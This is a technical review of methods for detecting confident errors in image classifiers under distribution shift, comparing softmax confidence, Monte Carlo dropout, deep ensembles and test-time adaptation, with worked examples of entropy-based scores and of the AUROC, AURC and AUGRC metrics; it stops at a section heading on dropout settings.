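# Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and test-time adaptation for detecting confident errors under distribution shift

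## Confident errors under distribution shift, and the scores meant to reveal them

A neural network classifier outputs a probability for every class. The highest of these, the softmax confidence, is the number that most software displays as the network's certainty. A wrong prediction with high softmax confidence is called a confident error. Such errors become more common under distribution shift, when the data a model receives in use differ from its training data. Researchers have tried three families of methods to address them. Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles produce several predictions for the same input and treat their spread as a sign of uncertainty, while test-time adaptation changes the model to suit the new data.

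In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained LeNet, a small, early image network, on the handwritten digits of MNIST, then tested the trained models on Not-MNIST, a collection of letters in assorted typefaces. None of a digit classifier's ten possible answers is right for a letter, so ideally it would spread its probability widely over the digits. Most of the methods they compared concentrated the probability on one digit instead. The clearest exception was stochastic variational inference, a Bayesian method that learns a distribution over the network's weights, but it also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits.

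Confident errors also occur without any shift. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) shows two ordinary test images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, that the EfficientNet classifier mislabeled, one as "typewriter keyboard" with 83.14% probability and the other as "stone wall" with 87.63%.

### Why softmax confidence gives no warning

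The last layer of a classifier computes one real number per class, the logit $z_c$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of (10, 5) and (−5, −10) both give the top class a probability of 0.993, although one might read the second pair as weak evidence for either class. The probabilities must also sum to one over the known classes, so none is left for the possibility that the input belongs to none of them.

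Training pushes the probabilities towards the right label on the training inputs but does not directly constrain them elsewhere, so far from the training data the output depends on how the network extrapolates. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) analysed this for networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and inside each region its logits are an affine function of the input, $Vx + a$. If an input $x$ is multiplied by a growing number $t$, $tx$ eventually stays within a single region. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) states this as a lemma. The logits are then $tVx + a$, and the gap between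 the top class and the runner-up grows roughly in proportion to $t$. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives a confidence of 0.88 and a gap of 8 gives 0.9997. Confidence therefore climbs towards 1 in almost every direction, whatever the input depicts.

The theorem covers less than its title may suggest, because it relies on scaling inputs up without limit and pixel values have a fixed range. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that this bound rules out arbitrarily high confidence but still allows high confidence. A Not-MNIST letter, for example, has the same pixel range as a digit. For such inputs, the theorem gives a reason to distrust extrapolation, but only experiments can show that confidence is too high.

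### Altered inputs, new sites and unknown classes

What a good score should do depends on how the data have changed. The mildest change alters the inputs but not their classes, as when a digit is rotated by thirty degrees. Ovadia and colleagues tested image networks on 80 such alterations, 16 types of distortion at five intensities each. Most later work uses the corruption benchmarks CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, which add noise, blur, weather effects and other distortions to standard image test sets at five severities. Every altered image keeps its label, so experimenters can measure accuracy and check whether uncertainty rises as accuracy falls.

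A new population or site can differ from the training data in several ways. Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021), in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, give changing weather and camera set-ups as examples from driving, and different imaging protocols and anatomical variety as examples from medicine. The share of each class may also change, for instance when a disease is more common among a hospital's patients than in the training data. Researchers cannot set the severity of such a shift, so they approximate it with datasets newly collected by others. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, used CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which were made by repeating the original collection procedure, and CINIC-10, which has the classes of CIFAR-10 but takes its pictures from ImageNet. Networks tend to do worse on all three, even though a person would hardly notice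 the difference.

Some inputs belong to no known class, like the letters in the digit experiment or a carnival procession in front of an automated car. Accuracy is uninformative on these inputs because every available answer is wrong. Experimenters can only test whether uncertainty is higher than on familiar inputs, which is called out-of-distribution detection.

A score can be good at detecting unfamiliar inputs but useless for detecting errors, or the reverse. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared nineteen uncertainty methods, eighteen of them on ImageNet. The Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an input's internal representation lies from those of the training classes, was the best at telling corrupted images from clean ones, but on clean images it could not tell right predictions from wrong ones. It had been fitted on corruptions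 of the same severity as those in the test, and its lead vanished at the next severity up. A score that flags all blurred photographs will waste the time of a reviewer looking for confident errors, because it also flags the ones the network classifies correctly.

The names for these situations overlap. Houben and colleagues list domain shift, dataset shift, covariate shift, concept drift and several more, and authors use them inconsistently. Here, "distribution shift" covers them all.

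### Two kinds of uncertainty

Uncertainty is aleatoric if it comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, which more data of the same kind would not remove, and epistemic if it comes from the model's lack of knowledge, which more data could remove. Hüllermeier and Waegeman introduce this standard distinction by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person might give fifty-fifty odds on both questions but could settle only the second by checking a dictionary, because only that uncertainty is epistemic.

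A digit classifier faces aleatoric uncertainty when a scrawl is halfway between a 3 and an 8, and epistemic uncertainty when it is shown a letter. Distribution shift can add both. A new scanner adds epistemic uncertainty by producing images unlike any in the training set, and heavy blur adds aleatoric uncertainty by destroying detail that no amount of training can recover. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that the boundary between the two types also depends on the set-up. Two classes that overlap on one feature may separate cleanly when a second is measured, so uncertainty that seemed irreducible can turn out to be reducible.

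A single network outputs one probability distribution, so an output of (0.5, 0.5) could reflect either a true coin toss or ignorance. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) assigns such a predictor zero epistemic uncertainty by construction, because its output cannot represent doubt about the distribution itself. This is the main reason for wanting several predictions instead of one.

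### Calibration and temperature scaling

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the observed share of correct predictions. If a network makes a thousand predictions with 90% confidence and about 900 are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. Calibration is a property of groups of predictions, and a well-calibrated model can still be useless. Ovadia and colleagues mention a model that ignores its input and always outputs the overall class frequencies. It is perfectly calibrated, but its outputs don't help identify which predictions are wrong.

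Temperature scaling is the usual repair for a network that is too confident across the board. It divides all logits by a single number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

An engineer chooses the temperature $T$ on held-out data so that confidence matches accuracy. With two classes and $T = 2$, a confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.91. Scaling never changes the predicted class. With two classes, it also keeps the inputs in the same order of confidence, so an error that ranked among the most confident predictions before scaling still does afterwards.

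The fitted $T$ also depends on the held-out data. Ovadia and colleagues found that temperature scaling gave low expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) on undistorted images, but the error grew considerably as the distortions became stronger. This is to be expected, because accuracy falls by an amount that depends on the shift, and a single number fitted beforehand cannot adjust to it.

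### Three families of methods, and two meanings of "TTA"

Monte Carlo dropout runs one trained network many times on the same input, each time with a different random set of units switched off. The spread of the outputs is the measure of uncertainty.

A deep ensemble consists of several networks, usually of the same design, trained independently from different random starting weights. The ensemble's prediction is the average of their outputs, and the differences between those outputs show how much the networks disagree. Because each member requires a full training run, ensembles typically have five to ten members.

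Unlike Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles, test-time adaptation updates the model using the unlabelled inputs it receives during deployment, often by entropy minimisation, which makes the model's predictions on those inputs more certain. Its purpose is to recover accuracy, and it usually produces a single prediction per input, so estimating uncertainty requires an additional step. Entropy minimisation also raises confidence without using labels, which is a drawback when the goal is to detect confident errors.

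In the literature, "TTA" may stand for test-time adaptation, which changes the model, or for test-time augmentation, which runs the unchanged model on several altered copies of one input, perhaps flipped, cropped or slightly recoloured. Test-time augmentation therefore produces several predictions per input, much as Monte Carlo dropout does. The claim that "TTA improves uncertainty" could refer to either method, and the paper's method section should make clear which. Both terms appear in full from here on.

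### From several predictions to one score

Suppose a method has produced $M$ predictions for one input, where $p_{m,c}$ is the probability that prediction $m$ gives to class $c$. The first step is to average them:

$$\bar p_c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{m,c}$$

One could average the logits instead, but Abe and colleagues describe averaging probabilities as far more common. The class with the highest $\bar p_c$ is the final answer. Four scores then follow from the same table of numbers. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged prediction:

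$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_c \bar p_c \log \bar p_c$$

It is zero when the average puts everything on one class and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of classes, when the average is uniform. Mean individual entropy applies the same formula to each prediction and averages afterwards:

$$\bar H = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

Mutual information is the difference between them:

$$I = H(\bar p) - \bar H$$

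This difference is never negative, and it is zero exactly when all predictions are identical, so it measures disagreement. Some papers call it the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and papers on active learning (choosing which examples to label next) call it BALD. Variance measures disagreement more directly, as the squared distance of each prediction from the average, summed here over the classes:

$$V = \sum_c \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \left(p_{m,c} - \bar p_c\right)^2$$

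Abe and colleagues derive that, if uncertainty is measured by $1 - \sum_c p_c^2$ instead of by entropy, the uncertainty of the ensemble's average prediction equals the average uncertainty of its members plus the variance $V$ of their predictions.

Researchers conventionally treat predictive entropy as total uncertainty, mean individual entropy as its aleatoric part and mutual information as its epistemic part. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes this split as standard in active learning, selective prediction (where a model may decline to answer) and out-of-distribution detection.

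A worked example with two classes and two predictors shows what the scores can measure. The logarithms are natural. Some papers use base 2, which changes 0.693 to 1.

| Predictor A | Predictor B | Average | Predictive entropy | Mean individual entropy | Mutual information | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.99) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 | 0.480 |
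| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 | 0 |

When both predictors output (0.5, 0.5), total uncertainty, measured by predictive entropy, is at its maximum and disagreement is zero. When they contradict each other with 99% confidence, the average and the predictive entropy are the same, but nearly all of the entropy comes from disagreement. A second prediction is worth computing in this case because either network alone would have looked safe, even though at least one of them is wrong.

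### The error that every predictor shares

Now suppose both predictors output (0.99, 0.01) when the second class is correct. Predictive entropy is 0.056, and mutual information and variance are zero. The same outputs also occur on inputs where both predictors are right, and any score computed from the outputs alone is the same in both cases. A threshold strict enough to reject the error would therefore also reject those correct predictions.

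How often this happens depends on how independent the predictors' mistakes are, and there are reasons to expect them to be related. Members of a deep ensemble normally share their architecture and training data. If every training image of a disease came from one scanner, every member can learn to recognise the scanner instead of the disease. Runs of Monte Carlo dropout even share the same weights.

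Abe and colleagues tested whether disagreement among an ensemble's members provides information on shifted data beyond the members' individual uncertainty. They used ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, each with five networks. They measured disagreement as the variance of the members' predictions, on both the original test sets and the shifted ones described above. Variance was higher on shifted data, but among inputs with the same average individual uncertainty, the difference was at most a few percentage points or statistically insignificant. When the members were individually confident, they disagreed about as rarely on shifted images as on original ones.

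Ensembles are still useful, since the same experiments confirm that an ensemble predicts better and estimates its uncertainty better than its individual members do. But the results give less reason to expect that networks which are each confidently wrong will disagree with one another. Finding the confident errors they share requires information from outside the predictions, such as labels from the new setting, a second sensor, or a measure of how far the input lies from the training data, though distance measures have the weaknesses that the Mahalanobis method showed.

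### Do the formulas separate the two kinds of uncertainty?

The case for the split rests on mutual information, which is how much uncertainty about the label would fall if one learned the model's true parameters. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) calls this conceptually pleasing and adds that the quantity is fundamentally Bayesian, because it treats the parameters as random. Five networks with different random starting points are at best a rough approximation of the distribution over parameters.

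Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, objected that mutual information measures conflict rather than ignorance. For a learner that treats every probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, a common way to represent ignorance, the formulas give 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and only 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty reaches its maximum of 1 bit for a learner split evenly between two certain and opposite answers, even though that learner has ruled out everything in between. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, use the same split learner to show how far definitions diverge. Its epistemic uncertainty is maximal when defined as disagreement, but close to minimal when defined by how many models remain plausible. For finding errors, the disagreement definition seems more useful,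 since averaging two opposite answers gives a 50/50 prediction however few models remain.

The experiments of Wimmer and colleagues are more troubling for practice. They tested ensembles of ten networks on images shrunk in steps, down to about 3×3 pixels. Accuracy collapsed and the aleatoric score rose, but mutual information stayed low and almost flat. When they reduced the amount of training data instead, the aleatoric score rose in three of four settings, although the noise in the data had not changed. The aleatoric score, which is the mean individual entropy, evidently reflects some epistemic uncertainty too.

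Mucsányi and colleagues found the same entanglement at larger scale. On ImageNet, the aleatoric and epistemic scores had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 for all twelve methods that yield a distribution of predictions, where 1 would mean the two scores ranked the images identically. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but this accounts for an estimated correlation of at most 0.45. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) reports that neither the entropy formulas nor a rival approach that models Gaussian noise on the logits separates the two kinds of uncertainty.

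In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers use the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many different quantities. In their analysis, mutual information only estimates how far uncertainty would fall with unlimited further data, and the estimate can be badly off. They propose starting from the decision and the loss it incurs. Squared error then leads to variance as the measure of uncertainty, and logarithmic loss leads to entropy, so the choice between these scores depends on how the loss penalizes mistakes. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) builds on this view and adds a bias term that compares predictions with an external truth. The shared confident error would fall under that term, which nobody can compute without labels.

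Others keep the two-way split but change the formula. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) uses variance class by class because, according to the paper, this avoids the violations that Wimmer and colleagues identified. The new formula is still computed from the same predictions, and it also gives zero in the bottom row of the table.

In the most recent objection, *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that some combinations of mutual information and mean individual entropy are arithmetically impossible when there are few predictions. If ten completely certain networks agree, mutual information is 0, and if one disagrees, it is 0.325. A value in between requires at least one network to be less certain, which raises mean individual entropy. The two scores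 therefore constrain each other whenever mean individual entropy is below $\log(2)/M$, where $M$ is the number of predictions. This threshold is about 0.07 for ten predictions and 0.14 for five. The general shape of the impossible region depends on a conjecture that the paper proves only for two classes, though the trained networks in its experiments were consistent with it.

Confident predictions cluster in this region, and larger networks make more of them. In tests with EfficientNet models of 4 to 41 million parameters, mutual information fell to about a fifth of total uncertainty for the largest model, while accuracy and the detection of unknown classes both improved. A low disagreement score from a large model therefore doesn't prove that the input resembles the training data, and a threshold chosen for one model will not carry over to a larger one. Mean individual entropy also often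 detected unknown classes better than mutual information did, although the textbook account recommends mutual information for that task.

These two numbers are therefore not a reliable basis for deciding whether to collect more data or accept the noise. Finding errors doesn't require separating the two kinds of uncertainty, only a score that ranks wrong predictions above right ones. In the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues, most methods came within 0.014 of a single ordinary network's AUROC on unshifted ImageNet images. AUROC here is the chance that a random error gets a higher uncertainty score than a random correct prediction.

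## Testing whether a score finds the errors

People compute an uncertainty score to decide whether to act on a prediction. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, call the component that makes this decision a supervisor. It accepts a prediction if the uncertainty is below a threshold and otherwise starts a fallback, such as stopping a car at the roadside or passing a scan to a doctor. The network's accuracy then matters only on the predictions the supervisor accepts, so a test has to count both the errors it accepts and the correct predictions it rejects.

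### Setting up the test

A test should compare scores on the same task, using the same architecture, training data and training procedure except where a method requires a difference, such as dropout layers. Otherwise, a score can look better only because its network is better. The tester also has to decide what counts as an error. Usually it is a wrong class, but *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) points out that accuracy often fails as a criterion when classes are very unequal in size or when the output is a label for every pixel, and its definitions allow other losses.

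The shifts tested should resemble those expected in use. A hospital about to replace its scanner needs to test on images from other scanners, and would learn little from testing the network on photos of house numbers. The comparison should also include an unshifted test set, so that readers can tell what the shift changed.

For each test input, the tester then records the score and whether the final prediction was wrong. For dropout and ensembles, the final prediction is the averaged one. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, found that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds very high softmax confidences to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. With a vision transformer (a large image network, here pretrained on ImageNet) on CIFAR-10, rounding affected 82% of predictions. The softmax baseline's AUROC was 0.86 in 32-bit arithmetic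 and 0.95 in 64-bit, so a new method could beat the 32-bit baseline and still do worse than the 64-bit one. They recommend 64-bit logits or temperature scaling before the softmax.

The remaining step is to measure how well the score ranks errors, whether its values match the accuracy, and how the error rate changes as the supervisor rejects more predictions. Repeated training runs show how much of a difference in results is due to chance. Jaeger and colleagues trained most of their networks five times, but ten times on a set of tissue images where results were volatile.

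### Ranking and rejection, on ten predictions

Suppose a network makes ten predictions and three are wrong. If we sort the predictions from most to least certain, the errors are at ranks 2, 8 and 10. As we accept predictions in that order, coverage is the share accepted so far, and risk is the error rate among them.

| Rank | Prediction | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 10% | 0% |
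| 2 | wrong | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | correct | 30% | 33% |
| 4 | correct | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | correct | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | correct | 60% | 17% |
| 7 | correct | 70% | 14% |
| 8 | wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | correct | 90% | 22% |
| 10 | wrong | 100% | 30% |

Failure-detection AUROC compares every error with every correct prediction and counts how often the error has the higher uncertainty $u$:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|E|\,|C|}\sum_{i \in E}\sum_{j \in C} \mathbb{1}[u_i > u_j]$$

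$E$ is the set of errors, $C$ is the set of correct predictions, and a tie counts as half. Here there are 3 × 7 = 21 pairs of an error and a correct prediction. The error at rank 2 is more uncertain than one correct prediction, the error at rank 8 is more uncertain than six, and the error at rank 10 is more uncertain than all seven. The AUROC is therefore 14/21, or 0.67. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1. AUROC does not depend on the error rate, so a network that is wrong 3% of the time can also have an AUROC of 0.67.

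The risk-coverage curve plots the last two columns against each other. Rejecting the three least certain predictions cuts the error rate from 30% to 14%. But the error rate is 50% among the two most certain predictions, which the AUROC of 0.67 does not show. An operator who accepts only this top fifth therefore has a higher error rate than one who accepts everything.

The area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, averages the risk over all levels of coverage, and lower is better. The ten values in the table average 0.237. A perfect ranking would put the errors at ranks 8, 9 and 10 and still score 0.065, because the errors are included as coverage approaches 100%. Some papers subtract this unavoidable part and report the remainder as excess AURC. AURC doesn't show where on the curve the risk is high, so a report on a real system should also state the risk at the coverage its operators intend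 to use. That figure applies only to data like those in the test. Jaeger and colleagues set thresholds for a 15% error limit on held-out CIFAR-100 images. The thresholds worked on similar images, but the error rate exceeded the limit on corrupted ones.

### Calibration is a separate property

To compute the expected calibration error, the tester sorts $N$ predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_K$ of similar confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin:

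$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|B_k|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_k) - \text{conf}(B_k)\bigr|$$

A network that is right 70% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.7 for every input has an ECE of 0, which is perfect. Its AUROC is 0.5, because every comparison is a tie, and no threshold can separate its errors from its correct answers. Suppose a second network has the same accuracy but reports 0.99 whenever it is right and 0.98 whenever it is wrong. A threshold between those two values catches every error, so its AUROC is 1, but its ECE is 0.29 with bins 0.1 wide.

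In real networks too, calibration can improve with little gain in error detection, though the effect is milder. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Jaeger and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.16 for a single softmax output and 0.07 for the average of 50 dropout runs. The AUROC hardly moved, from 0.865 to 0.866, so judging by calibration alone would overstate how much dropout helped find the errors.

Temperature scaling also leaves the ranking by softmax confidence unchanged, according to *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), but this is only roughly true with more than two classes. For example, an output of (0.52, 0.24, 0.24) has higher confidence than (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) before scaling but lower confidence at a temperature of 2.

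Many papers on uncertainty report negative log-likelihood and the Brier score instead. If $p_{i,c}$ is the probability that prediction $i$ gives to class $c$, and $y_i$ is the true class, then

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_{i,y_i}, \qquad \text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_c \bigl(p_{i,c} - \mathbb{1}[c = y_i]\bigr)^2$$

Lower is better for both negative log-likelihood and the Brier score. They are proper scoring rules, which means that a model gets its best expected score by outputting the true probabilities. One confident error can increase the negative log-likelihood without limit. For example, a probability of 0.001 for the true class adds 6.9 to the sum. The Brier score is at most 2 per prediction.

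Negative log-likelihood and the Brier score both mix accuracy, ranking and calibration into one number, which can mislead anyone looking for errors. With two classes, a network that always reports 0.7 confidence gets a negative log-likelihood of 0.61 and a Brier score of 0.42, while one that separates its errors perfectly gets 1.18 and 0.58. Lower is better on both measures, so they favor the constant score even though it can't distinguish errors from correct predictions. Both measures also require class probabilities, so they can't evaluate mutual information or a distance to the training data.

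Gopal (2021), in *Why Calibration Error Is Wrong Given Model Uncertainty*, objects to using calibration error for ensembles and Bayesian models. These methods spread their belief over many candidate models, while the data come from only one. In Gopal's example, each candidate is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the belief about its centre is a bell curve around 0, also with a standard deviation of 1. If the true centre is 0.5, only about 31% of observations fall below the predicted median, instead of half. The calibration error never reaches zero, however much data there is, even though the model gave the truth a high probability. A sensible state of belief can therefore fail the test. This seems right as a point about belief, but it matters less to the operator of a supervisor, who needs to know whether predictions made with 90% confidence are right nine times in ten on the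 data at hand.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs is another task

Researchers often say the purpose of out-of-distribution detection is to catch a classifier's errors. But they usually test whether a score separates inputs from two sources, and Jaeger and colleagues argue that this doesn't measure whether the score catches errors.

Results on iWildCam, a collection of photographs from wildlife cameras, show how much detecting shift differs from detecting errors. A convolutional network correctly classified 76.2% of test images from the same source as its training data and 73.2% of those from other cameras. On an equal mixture of the two, a perfect shift detector that rejected every image from a new camera would discard half the photographs but lower the error rate only from 25.3% to 23.8%. Nearly three quarters of the discarded images would have been classified correctly.

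The Mahalanobis distance again detects unfamiliar inputs well but errors poorly. When Jaeger and colleagues trained a vision transformer on house-number digits and tested it on digits mixed with CIFAR-10 pictures, the distance reached an AUROC of 0.993, against 0.981 for softmax confidence. They then trained a transformer to sort CIFAR-100 pictures into broad groups, leaving one class out of each group, and tested it on the held-out classes. The network had not seen any of these classes in training, but it still put 80% of the pictures in the right group. For detecting its errors, the distance had an AUROC of 0.576, barely better than chance, while softmax confidence reached 0.818.

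When the unfamiliar inputs come from new classes, the usual protocol labels every familiar input as one to accept, even if the network misclassifies it. This penalises a score for flagging real errors. Jaeger and colleagues exclude misclassified familiar inputs when they test on new classes.

### How the softmax baseline fared

The same paper contains the broadest comparison of these scores. It argues that comparing methods by AUROC can be unfair. Many methods change the classifier, through dropout or a different training loss, so each method is tested on a different set of errors, and AUROC can improve even when a method makes the network worse. In the ten-prediction example, suppose a new training method leaves the scores alone but turns the correct prediction at rank 9 into an error. The network now makes four errors instead of three, but AUROC rises from 0.67 to 0.79 because the extra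 error is easy to catch. AURC correctly gets worse, rising from 0.237 to 0.258. For this reason, Jaeger and colleagues made AURC their main measure.

The tests used six datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (house-number digits), iWildCam, CAMELYON17 (tissue images from several hospitals) and BREEDS, which regroups ImageNet photographs so that the test set contains subtypes missing from training. The shifts were 15 kinds of corruption at five intensities, new cameras, new hospitals, new subtypes and entirely new classes.

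The benchmark compared a baseline, softmax confidence from a single network, with predictive entropy, the largest logit, and several scores from 50 Monte Carlo dropout runs. It also included three methods that train the network to assess its own predictions: ConfidNet, in which an add-on to the classifier learns to predict the probability of the true class; DeepGamblers, which learns when to abstain; and DeVries and Taylor's method, which learns a confidence output. Mahalanobis distance was tested only with the vision transformer. Deep ensembles were not tested, so the benchmark can't show how they compare.

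The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000 for the convolutional networks on five shifts that leave the classes unchanged.

| Score | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, new subtypes | BREEDS, new subtypes | iWildCam, new cameras | CAMELYON17, new hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, one network | 93.0 | 230 | 175 | 69.5 | 143 |
| Dropout, averaged softmax | 81.4 | 217 | 173 | 65.9 | 151 |
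| Dropout, mutual information | 88.2 | 221 | 176 | 71.0 | 164 |
| ConfidNet | 88.8 | 232 | 176 | 144 | 132 |
| DeepGamblers | 88.8 | 376 | 185 | 88.8 | 218 |

Jaeger and colleagues concluded that none of the methods from the literature beats the softmax baseline across a realistic range of shifts, but their "softmax baselines" include the averaged dropout softmax. Their table is fairly favourable to Monte Carlo dropout, since averaging the runs beat the single network on four of the five shifts. The more elaborate scores did less well. Mutual information did worse than plain averaged confidence on every shift in the table, although both come from the same 50 runs. It also wasn't relatively stronger on new classes than on familiar data, although that would be expected from the textbook distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

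Dropout's advantage over the single network on corrupted CIFAR-10 came from accuracy, which rose from 72.8% to 75.0%. Its AUROC was practically the same, so dropout made fewer errors but was no better at finding the ones that remained. That is still a gain for a deployed system, but it didn't come from the uncertainty estimate.

On unshifted CIFAR-100, ConfidNet had a higher AUROC than averaged dropout (0.889 against 0.875), consistent with its original publication. But its classifier was less accurate (73.3% against 75.5%), and its AURC was worse (72.7 against 67.0, where lower is better).

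The main result has exceptions. ConfidNet was clearly best on the new hospitals, and the largest logit and the Mahalanobis distance did well on new classes from a very different source. Models with dropout could also do much worse than those without. On the new hospitals, a vision transformer was 60.5% accurate with dropout and 83.4% without, and its AURC was nearly five times as high with dropout. The two versions also used different learning rates, so dropout may not be the cause. Both were 99.6% accurate on the familiar hospitals, so anyone who had tested them only there would have had no warning of the difference.

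### A revised metric, and results since

Two years later, an overlapping group stopped recommending AURC. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) showed that it gives too much weight to the most confident errors. An error at confidence rank $r$ counts towards the risk at every coverage from $r$ onwards, and each error raises the risk more at low coverage, where few predictions are accepted. Among 1,000 predictions, an error at rank 1 adds about eleven times as much to AURC as an error at rank 500.

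As a result, AURC can improve when the ranking gets worse. If the three errors in the ten-prediction example move to ranks 5, 6 and 8, AUROC drops from 0.67 to 0.62, but AURC improves from 0.237 to 0.183.

Their replacement divides the number of accepted errors by all predictions, not only by the accepted ones. They call this the generalised risk, and the area under its curve AUGRC. It is the share of all cases that end up as undetected errors, averaged over thresholds, and it follows directly from accuracy $a$ and AUROC:

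$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC})\,a\,(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

The ten predictions give 0.07 + 0.045 = 0.115. Improving either accuracy or AUROC always lowers this metric. An error at rank 1 of 1,000 now counts twice as much as one at rank 500.

AURC gives confident errors so much weight that a handful of images can change how it ranks methods. On CIFAR-10, it ranked a dropout score above DeepGamblers, even though DeepGamblers was more accurate and had the better confidence ranking. Four very confident errors, out of 446 in total, produced the first four peaks of DeepGamblers' risk curve. Traub and colleagues looked at the most confident errors of both methods and found ambiguous or mislabeled images. AUGRC is therefore the better choice for comparing methods. For an operator concerned about confident errors, the risk at a chosen coverage, which Traub and colleagues also recommend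 for applications, is more informative than either AURC or AUGRC.

The new metric changed which three methods ranked best on five of the six datasets, but the main finding held. No score consistently beat softmax confidence, though dropout improved on softmax confidence in most settings. This re-analysis used the same experimental set-up, so it checks the metric but is not an independent replication.

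The newer evidence is mixed. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* reviews the field and also concludes that elaborate scores rarely outperform simple ones at detecting errors. It cites a medical-imaging benchmark under distribution shift where no score was always best. *ShiftGuard* (2026) tested softmax confidence, entropy and a feature distance in a single run on a ten-class image classifier. Confidence and entropy ranked the errors almost identically. The distance ranked them worse, and adding it to the other two made error detection worse. The classifier most often confused cats and dogs, and there is little reason to expect such familiar animals to lie far from the training data.

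Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, report the opposite. Their score, CANARY, measures how typical an input's internal features are of its class, using the part of those features to which softmax confidence is insensitive. Across five networks, it matched or beat softmax confidence in 382 of 385 shifted test conditions on excess AURC, and in 379 on AUROC. Because the two measures agree, a quirk of AURC is unlikely to explain the result. The gains were smaller for networks whose softmax confidence already ranked errors well. Shin and Kim were also testing their own score, as ConfidNet's inventors originally did. However, they tuned it only on familiar data, and the largest gains came on natural shifts, which matter most for a deployed model, such as ObjectNet's images of everyday objects in unusual positions.

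## Building a Monte Carlo dropout estimator

Dropout began as a way to prevent overfitting. At each training step it sets a random share of a layer's units to zero, so that no unit can depend on the presence of any other. That share is the dropout rate, written $p$ here. (Some papers use $p$ for the share of units that stay on, so check before copying a number.) Most software also divides the surviving outputs by $1-p$, which keeps the layer's average output the same. Engineers normally switch dropout off after training and let the full network make one prediction. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on:

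1. Train the network with dropout in the chosen layers, using the usual loss and weight decay, a penalty on large weights.
2. At prediction time, keep the dropout layers active and everything else in its normal prediction mode. Switching a whole PyTorch model back to training mode is a common mistake, because batch normalisation layers then make each prediction depend on the other inputs in the batch.
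3. Run the same input through the network $T$ times, drawing a new random mask (the set of units switched off) each time.
4. Average the $T$ softmax outputs to get the final prediction.
5. Compute predictive entropy, mutual information or variance from the same $T$ outputs.

*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) proposed Monte Carlo dropout and demonstrated it on an image of a handwritten 1 rotated in twelve steps. A LeNet with a dropout rate of 0.5 before its last layer classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the rest as 7. On the two images classified as 5, the outputs varied widely across 100 passes, although a single pass could give a softmax value close to 1. The paper suggests asking a person to label such images.

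### Rate, layers and number of passes

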